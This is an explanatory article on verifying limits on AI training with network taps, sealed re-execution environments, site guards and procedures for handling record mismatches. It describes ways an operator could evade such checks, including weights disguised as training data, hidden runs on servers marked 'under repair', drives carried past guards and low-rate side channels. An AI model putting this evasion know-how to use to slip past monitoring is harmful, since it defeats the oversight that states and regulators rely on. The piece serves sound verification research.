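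The operator could disguise a copy of the model's weights as training data. An 810-gigabyte model hidden among 62 terabytes of text would make up about 1.3 per cent of the total. With about 230 random checks, the verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting part of it, if the sealed computers can recognise disguised weights.

The verifier still has to re-execute the training computation to confirm which workload ran. The tap's hashes commit the operator to the training data and any checkpoint that leaves the cluster, but they don't cover checkpoints that stay inside. The operator has to commit to those separately, or the verifier has to tap the storage links.

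A traffic record can identify the hardware that took part only down to the boundary where the traffic is recorded. For inference, the boundary can be drawn around a unit of a few hundred chips, so the record shows which unit answered a request. If the boundary surrounds all 16,384 chips of a training run like Llama 3's, the record shows only that the work took place somewhere among them. Signed job entries from the chips could narrow this down. Cankaya also suggests timing how long a server takes to return data supposedly held in its memory, since fetching the data from another server should take one or two microseconds longer. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing probe on the network can tell two servers apart in this way.

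The tap also changes what the operator has to log. It commits to the traffic itself as the traffic passes, whereas a hash tree can preserve a false log entry. The operator has to explain the traffic afterwards, partly with the scheduler log, so each log entry should list the range of hashes that belongs to the job. The operator also has to keep the data that matches those hashes.

This helps with completeness. The administrator who secretly trains a model on 200 servers marked "under repair" may log in from outside the boundary. That session would pass through the tap, and so would any training data that comes in. The verifier receives hashes for both, and the manifest has to account for them. It is still unclear how much of a real cluster's traffic an operator could explain this way, and Cankaya asks engineers for help with this question.

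### When a record does not match

A check in the sealed environment can fail in three ways. First, the operator may be unable to produce data that matches a hash. Cankaya treats this as an outright failure, which seems fair because an honest operator can guard against broken disks by keeping a second copy. Second, the data may match but re-execution may give a different answer, possibly because the operator declared the wrong model or settings, or because of a technical fault. Third, the computers in the sealed environment may produce conflicting results and release none, so both sides have to investigate the environment.

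A mismatch can occur without cheating, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory and the checking software can have bugs. Cankaya compares the danger of overreacting to a mismatch with the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but the verifier must still reject some excuses to deter cheating.

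Suppose that one honest record in 10,000 fails to reproduce and the verifier checks 3,000 records a day. It will find about 110 innocent mismatches a year. If the operator also falsifies one record in 10,000, the total rises to about 220. The increase would show up in the statistics, but no single mismatch would look unusual. One mismatch is enough to catch the operator only if the verifier can prove it was deliberate, which weakens Cankaya's argument that a covert adversary is easy to deter because the verifier has to catch it only once.

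Cankaya replies that the two sides must test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on a series of investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the investigations and invites suggestions. A sensible first step would be to repeat the re-execution. If the second attempt reproduces the operator's answer, the fault was probably in the sealed environment. If the mismatch persists, the verifier could check other records from the same servers, because a faulty chip should also cause errors in permitted work and may appear in the repair records.

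According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier could respond to growing suspicion by asking for clarification, carrying out a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks in one place, demanding a temporary pause of the cluster, or imposing partial penalties. Each step burdens the operator more than the last, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many unexplained mismatches justify each one.

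### Secrets, guards and second sites

An operator might refuse the design because it lets the verifier's computers work on the operator's weights, training data and customers' messages inside the sealed environment. Cankaya concedes that a leak of even a few bits could matter. For instance, the verifier's computers could deliberately cause a disagreement so that no result is released, which would convey one bit to the verifier. The two sides would therefore have to agree on a maximum number of faults. The sealed environment may fill only three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than the whole data centre.

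Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle on a smaller scale. The CIVET and TRIS systems analyse a warhead's radiation inside a closed device and show inspectors only a simple conclusion, such as pass or fail. Checking a language model takes far more computation, so these systems are a stronger precedent for giving inspectors a limited answer than for securing the computers that produce it.

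The design also depends on guarded premises, because an employee could carry an 810-gigabyte model out of the building on a pocket-sized drive and no tap would record it. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves, which equipment they touch, the taps' cabling, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. This means a permanent presence at every monitored site, much more than the few inspections a year that Moscow offered in 1963.

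No guard can stop every signal, because a server could, for example, send data by varying its radio emissions or its load on the power line. Cankaya thinks that keeping such channels below a few kilobits per second is far more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a model the size of Llama 3 would take about 205 years, which is too slow to get a secretly trained model out of the building. But a page of text would take less than half a minute, so an operator could train a model secretly, keep it inside and ask it questions with short answers. To prevent this, the verifier has to account for the chips' time as well as their traffic. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and suggest taps inside the cluster as a second safeguard.

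Training across several sites makes the boundary harder to draw. If both sites have taps, the verifier can check that whatever leaves one arrives at the other by comparing hashes of the data. The volume may be a problem. Two sites that exchange a full set of changes to a 405-billion-parameter model every ten seconds send about 810 gigabytes each time, which requires at least seven 100-gigabit links and produces about 380 petabytes in 54 days. At Cankaya and colleagues' price, the hard drives to store all of it might cost less than €7 million, but the gateway would have to keep up without slowing the training. If one of the sites has no tap, the check fails, because the verifier can't tell what that site does with the data.

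Baker and colleagues point out that encryption can also make the taps useless unless the operator shares the keys. Cankaya and colleagues would place the gateway where the operator has already decrypted the traffic, or have the operator store the keys with its records.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Many of the parts are ordinary products, but nobody has combined them into a complete system:

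| Part | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Copying and time-stamping traffic | In commercial use; Deutsche Börse has installed 60 devices at its Frankfurt exchange |
| Removing hidden messages from packets | Prototype at 100 gigabits per second, built on a reprogrammable switch |
| Hashing at high speed | Research design at about 34 gigabits per second per core; Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
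| Complete gateway | Simulation at 39 megabits per second |
| Exact re-execution of inference | Demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters |
| Filling memory with random data | Early experiments |
| Taps on the links between chips | Engineers are still studying whether splitters work at these speeds |
| Sealed environment for AI workloads | On paper only |
| Procedure for investigating mismatches | Not yet written |

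The stock-exchange taps are a useful precedent because regulators also deal with traders who try to hide their activity, though traders do not own the buildings where the taps are installed. In Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the main protection against a malicious tap is to keep it simple enough for inspectors to examine physically and leave all complicated analysis to other computers.

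Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, treat network taps as one of six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | What it provides | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips computed | Some versions are common, but current ones are unlikely to be robust |
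| Network taps | Traffic to compare with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, with re-execution | Power and other readings to compare with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to implement |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents |
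| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's help | Has precedents, and one state may be able to do it alone |

They expect operators to be able to get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. Fixing the first could mean replacing 4 million H100s with insecure security features, which would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Taps avoid that cost, but monitoring every chip closely could require millions of taps.

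Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the same device by publishing its design, supervising its manufacture and taking random samples apart. Cankaya instead has each side use its own processors and check the other's. This approach seems better suited to states that expect sabotage, although it needs more equipment and creates more chances for two untampered machines to produce outputs that don't match. In a domestic system, where a regulator and a company may both accept a device from an independent laboratory, shared vetting would probably be simpler.

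Both designs leave gaps that staff are likely to know about, because someone has to disguise a model as training data, log in to the servers "under repair" or carry the drive past the guards. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Llama 3, which probably leaves out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret run could involve far fewer people, especially if AI takes over more of the engineering, but the operator may need to involve more people if a tap forces it to disguise its traffic.
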